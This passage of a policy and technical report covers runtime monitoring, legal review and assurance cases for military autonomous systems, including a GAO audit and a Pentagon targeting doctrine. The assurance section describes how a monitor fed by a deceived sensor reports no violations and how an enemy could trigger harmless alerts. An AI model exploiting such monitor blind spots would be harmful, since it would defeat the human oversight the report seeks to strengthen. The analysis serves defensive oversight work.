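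NATO's Principles of Responsible Use, which the allies adopted in 2021, are a political commitment. Under the principle of governability, users must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles contain nearly the same wording. A monitor can provide this ability if someone has defined "unintended" in advance. For the example aircraft, leaving the boundary is easy to define and detect. An attack on an ambulance is also unintended, but the monitor may miss it because of the perception limit.

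Military airworthiness rules mainly address crashes. STANAG 4671, NATO's standard for fixed-wing uncrewed aircraft between 150 kilograms and 20 tonnes, requires an emergency recovery capability. This can be a means of ending the flight immediately or a recovery procedure started by the crew or by the aircraft itself. An aircraft that starts the procedure itself also needs a way to detect the failure. The civil standard ASTM F3269-21 is more specific, because it treats the monitor and the switch as separate trusted components. In Britain, the Military Aviation Authority requires a safety case for each air system throughout its life, and monitor logs are suitable evidence for keeping it up to date.

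Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties, when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Article 36 does not require states to monitor the weapon afterwards, although a reviewer's conclusion may depend on how people use it. For example, a reviewer might find an autonomous interceptor lawful at sea, away from shipping lanes, but not over a city. An engineer can write that condition as a geographic rule for a monitor to enforce. If the logs record frequent overrides by crews, the legal office has a reason to review the weapon again.

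| Provision | Force | Monitoring in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the US department | Implied, because the weapon must stop or ask when it cannot keep to its limits |
| Responsible AI tenets | US policy memorandum | Advised |
| UK reliability principle, applied through JSP 936 | Binding on ministry projects | Continuing review and testing required, method left open |
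| NATO principle of governability | Political commitment | Ability to detect unintended consequences |
| STANAG 4671 | Binding where a nation adopts it | Recovery capability required, automatic detection only for some designs |
| Article 36 | Treaty law for its parties | Absent, because the duty concerns the review of new weapons |

None of these provisions requires a specification in a formal language. Two contractors could therefore both claim to monitor the same limit while one checks the aircraft's position 50 times a second and the other once a minute. A procurement office can prevent this by requiring the exact rule, the checking interval and the definition of each term in the contract, and by running the rule on test traces before it accepts the system.

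### Faster approvals

American officials are under pressure to approve systems quickly. In December 2025, GAO urged the Pentagon to update its testing policies so that troops get weapons faster, and made 13 recommendations, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further for counter-drone weapons in a memorandum of 28 September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists several of its instructions:

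- Legal reviewers should finish within ten days of receiving the information they need.
- A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk.
- Approvers must use existing test results and documents from other services and agencies to speed up approvals for commanders facing the same threat.
- Where tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, approvers will issue interim or time-limited approvals while the longer documentation is completed.

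Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance in November (Vincent, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, 2026), so details may differ in the final text.

A base without counter-drone weapons is exposed to attack while it waits for approval, which is a good argument for speed. The memorandum requires commanders to weigh that danger alongside the danger of using the weapon. Monitoring fits this approach because it can supply evidence during an interim approval that a longer review would have required beforehand. An approver could allow 90 days of use on condition that the unit submits its logs, including every violation and unnecessary intervention. But a monitor can't replace the review if the first serious violation would be an interceptor falling on a town.

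The instruction to reuse evidence needs more care. In Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' winter and summer example, only a small part of the old record still counted, even though the new conditions were probably no harder. Facing "the same threat" does not guarantee that the new conditions are no harder. An interceptor that worked in a desert may face the same type of drone above a crowded port, where birds, cranes and civilian aircraft appear on its radar. Before using the weapon, the receiving unit can run the monitor's input rules on local recordings to check whether its conditions lie within those tested.

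More autonomous weapons are likely to need such checks soon. Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to reach initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Its early milestones concern guidance to the force, robotics careers, legislation and the choice of a commander (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### What the October 2026 audit found

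GAO's audit *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes a division of responsibility in which the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes guidance on Responsible AI, and the armed services and defence agencies carry it out. Within the CDAO, a Responsible AI Division is responsible for building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and for removing policy barriers.

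Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that that division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 implementation plan were unfinished. The council where the services share experience did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration would have helped them during that time.

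GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the four main armed services, each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and other tools for surveillance and tactical decisions.

| Question to the ten officials | Answers |
|---|---|
| Will someone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 don't know |
| Do the project's requirements align with the Responsible AI tenets? | 4 no |
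| Has your office identified risks of using the system in operations? | 6 yes, 4 no |

The four negative answers and the three "don't know" answers come from the KJZZ report, and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds the seven who expected monitoring and the four offices that had identified no risks. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps towards the tenets, and Czyz pointed out that some were at an early stage. An official who doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a prototype may not have reached that decision yet. But it is late to start considering monitoring if the design already prevents a monitor from reading the necessary data.

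GAO did not choose the ten projects at random and cautions against generalising from them. They are about 3 per cent of the 378 that the department had reported by February 2026. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share between about 7 and 65 per cent. Taking one project per organisation also gives a small agency the same weight as the Army. The officials answered between June and August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy made speed a priority, so the survey does not measure that strategy's effect.

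"Continuously monitored" is also a broad description that could cover a formal monitor that blocks a weapon release or an analyst who reads a monthly accuracy report. The seven positive answers are therefore weak evidence that those systems have runtime monitors of the kind described earlier. A follow-up survey could ask which rules each monitor checks, how quickly it reaches a verdict, and who has the authority to act on that verdict.

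According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the audit, the Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics. A runtime monitor needs no source code, so it can check such a product as long as the contract guarantees access to the inputs and outputs.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's need for staff. The department agreed with both recommendations but had implemented neither by 22 October. An earlier GAO report, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), found that the department was one of four agencies whose policies did not require them to collect lessons from AI purchases. Without such a requirement, one programme's record of missed dangers and nuisance activations may never reach the team that buys the next system.

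In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth defended the emphasis on speed, saying that moving too slowly posed a greater risk to national security than imperfect alignment. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology disputes that safety and usefulness conflict. He told Military Times that responsible AI should be seen as the same thing as AI that works in operations, because testing shows users what a system can and cannot do. Auto GCAS supports his view, since the pilots and aircraft it saved remained available to the Air Force. It doesn't settle the dispute about speed, because the Air Force first installed it only after long development and testing.

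### AI that acts under human monitoring

In April 2026, the Pentagon made an unannounced revision to its doctrine for choosing targets. The document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg News reviewed a copy and described it in June. The doctrine calls current practice "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. A new chapter on the future anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

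"Monitoring" here means a person watching the AI, not a runtime monitor. The change also reverses what happens when that person does nothing. In the Guarded Swarms simulation, the swarm stayed where it was when the supervisor's authorisation came too late. If the AI had been allowed to start the mission unless the supervisor objected, the same delay would have let it go ahead. Under that rule, a distracted supervisor or a broken radio link leads to an attack rather than a missed one. That may be the better default for an air defence battery under fire, but it is hard to justify for an attack on a building that will still be there in an hour.

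A Pentagon official asked about the doctrine said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The statement is about present systems, so it does not strictly contradict the doctrine's chapter, which describes possible future ones. The word "critical" weakens the promise, because an official could keep it by calling fewer decisions critical.

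Auditors could use formal monitoring to test the official's statement. If every weapon logs its release commands and the messages that authorise them, auditors can check the logs against the release rule and list each release without a current authorisation from a named person. This would show whether someone approved each attack, but not whether that person had time to examine the target or approved it out of habit.

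According to NDTV, the document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, says that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for clear ethical guidelines. It does not supply those guidelines. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tools they use.

Campaigners think the current standard of "appropriate" human judgment is too weak and want to require meaningful human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The AI company Anthropic, which has supplied the Pentagon's classified networks, says its technology is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

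Several targeting experts, however, told Bloomberg that more automation could correct human mistakes. The revision came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a primary school beside a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. One suggestion is to compare each proposed target automatically with public maps and refer anomalies to a person. This would be a runtime monitor that stops a target from proceeding without review if an independent map shows a school, hospital or similar site there. The rule is promising because its evidence comes from outside the military's own target data. It would miss a school that had opened since the last map update, and reviewers would need the authority and time to stop the attack.

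Critics and defenders are partly discussing different functions. An automatic check that can only stop or delay an attack is much less dangerous to civilians than software that starts one. A commander can support such a check without accepting software that starts attacks, although a needless delay may still endanger the commander's own troops.

### Updating an assurance case while a system is in service

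An assurance case written before deployment becomes outdated when the software, the surroundings or the enemy's methods change. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose linking the monitors to the argument itself. They write the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that breaks a main claim into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The framework is meant to work as follows:

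1. During design, engineers label each claim that depends on later evidence. The label identifies the monitor responsible, the rule it checks and the estimated cost of replacing the evidence.
2. In operation, an *assumption monitor* checks a condition that the design relied on, such as the accuracy of a sensor. If the condition fails, the claim is marked "reopened" and linked to the log.
3. A *confidence monitor* keeps a numerical score for a claim and reopens the claim if the score falls below a threshold, for example 0.95.
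4. After an update or a persistent alert, engineers collect the logs, incident reports and changes to the model, and classify each affected claim as valid, invalid or uncertain.
5. They replace the missing evidence with a new proof, simulation or manual review, giving priority according to cost and danger. They then close the claim and adjust the monitor's threshold if necessary.

For the example aircraft, the updates might look like this:

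| Claim before deployment | Monitor result | Consequence for the case |
|---|---|---|
| The position is accurate to within 10 m | Satellite and inertial positions differ by 25 m | Reopen the claim and examine both sensors |
| Wind in the area stays below 10 m/s | Measured wind is 14 m/s | Reopen the claim and every claim about turning distance |
| At most 1% of missions breach the boundary | First breach, on mission 301 | Confidence falls from 95% to about 80%, so reopen the claim |

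The wind measurement affects several claims because the recovery function depends on it. With a tailwind of 14 metres per second, the aircraft needs about 295 metres to turn away from the boundary, compared with 160 metres in still air. An engineer who updated only the weather claim would leave a false claim about the recovery function in the case. The framework's main advantage over a folder of reports is that it records such connections between claims.

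The third row uses the statistical confidence calculated from the number of missions. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest other ways to calculate the scores, including Bayesian networks, which pass changes in probability from one claim to others that depend on it, and Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an assessor leave part of a belief undecided. A score of 0.95 may represent much stronger evidence under one method than under another.

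Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design stage of this framework. They tried it on an invented mission in which a robot measures radiation in a nuclear store.

| Part of the framework | State |
|---|---|
| Checking the robot's safety controller with formal models | Done for the example |
| Regenerating the argument when PRISM results change | Built as a software plugin |
| Linking results from RoboChart, the other modelling tool | Manual |
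| Adding the labels that connect claims to monitors | Manual |
| Assumption monitors and confidence scores in operation | Future work |
| Automatic analysis of which claims a change affects | Future work |

PRISM calculates the probability of events in a model, such as the robot entering a forbidden zone. When an engineer saves a changed list of properties, the plugin reruns PRISM and writes the new results into the argument, which removes a source of copying errors. Engineers add the monitor labels by hand after the plugin generates the argument, so a team would have to make sure that regenerating it does not delete them.

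The plugin cannot check whether a property expresses the right claim. One property is described as guaranteeing that warning-level radiation always switches the robot to its cautious mode, but the printed formula requires only that a warning reading and the cautious mode coincide at some point in the mission. A robot that ignored the first warning and reacted to the second would satisfy it. The paper is also inconsistent about critical radiation, in most places saying that the robot halts where it stands and in one that it withdraws immediately. Unless a person notices such differences, the tool will keep producing a tidy, up-to-date argument for the wrong claim.

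Automatically updating an assurance case carries further risks in defence. If a monitor relies on the same deceived sensor as the system it checks, it will report no violations, and a confidence score based on its log will rise while the danger grows. The score should therefore count only missions in which an independent source confirmed the result. An enemy who learns how the case works could also trigger harmless violations to ground a fleet. Reopening a claim does not protect an aircraft already in flight, which still needs a recovery function.

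Someone also has to decide in advance how a reopened claim affects operations. A doubt about position accuracy might ground every aircraft of the type, while a doubt about one area's weather might close only that area. Otherwise, the decision falls to a commander who needs the aircraft that night. The certifier and the commander could agree on a short list of claims that, if reopened, would suspend flights until an engineer has examined them, and record who may make an exception.

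### Evidence for each reader

The same monitor produces evidence for people who make very different decisions, such as a regulator who has months to decide and an operator who has seconds. The table assumes that the contract gives the armed force access to the monitor's complete logs and exact rules.

| Reader and moment | Monitoring evidence they can use | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier, before approval | Exact rules, proofs about the monitor, fault tests, flights in which the monitor only logged its commands | Whether the rules cover every serious danger, and how an enemy will adapt |
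| Certifier, in service | Reopened claims, breaches and needless interventions per flight hour, listed by software version | Dangers without a rule, and failures the sensors did not record |
| Legal reviewer, before adoption and after major changes | Conditions of lawful use written as rules, with examples that each rule barely permits or forbids | Whether a judgement of distinction or proportionality is right |
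| Commander, before a mission | Confirmation that the right limits are loaded, hazards without a working monitor, margins from flights in similar conditions | Survival under fire, and tactics the force has not met before |
| Operator, during a mission | Verdict, time left to act, age and source of the data | Whether an opponent has deceived the sensors |
| Soldier near the system, during a mission | A warning light, sound or radio message, if the designers provided one | The reason for the warning, and any danger the monitor has missed |
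| Investigator, after an accident | The trace from before the intervention, the rule in force and the record of who authorised what | What would have happened without the intervention, which needs a reconstruction |
| Auditor or legislator, each year | Share of systems with working monitors, and totals of breaches, justified interventions and needless ones | Whether a particular attack was lawful or wise |
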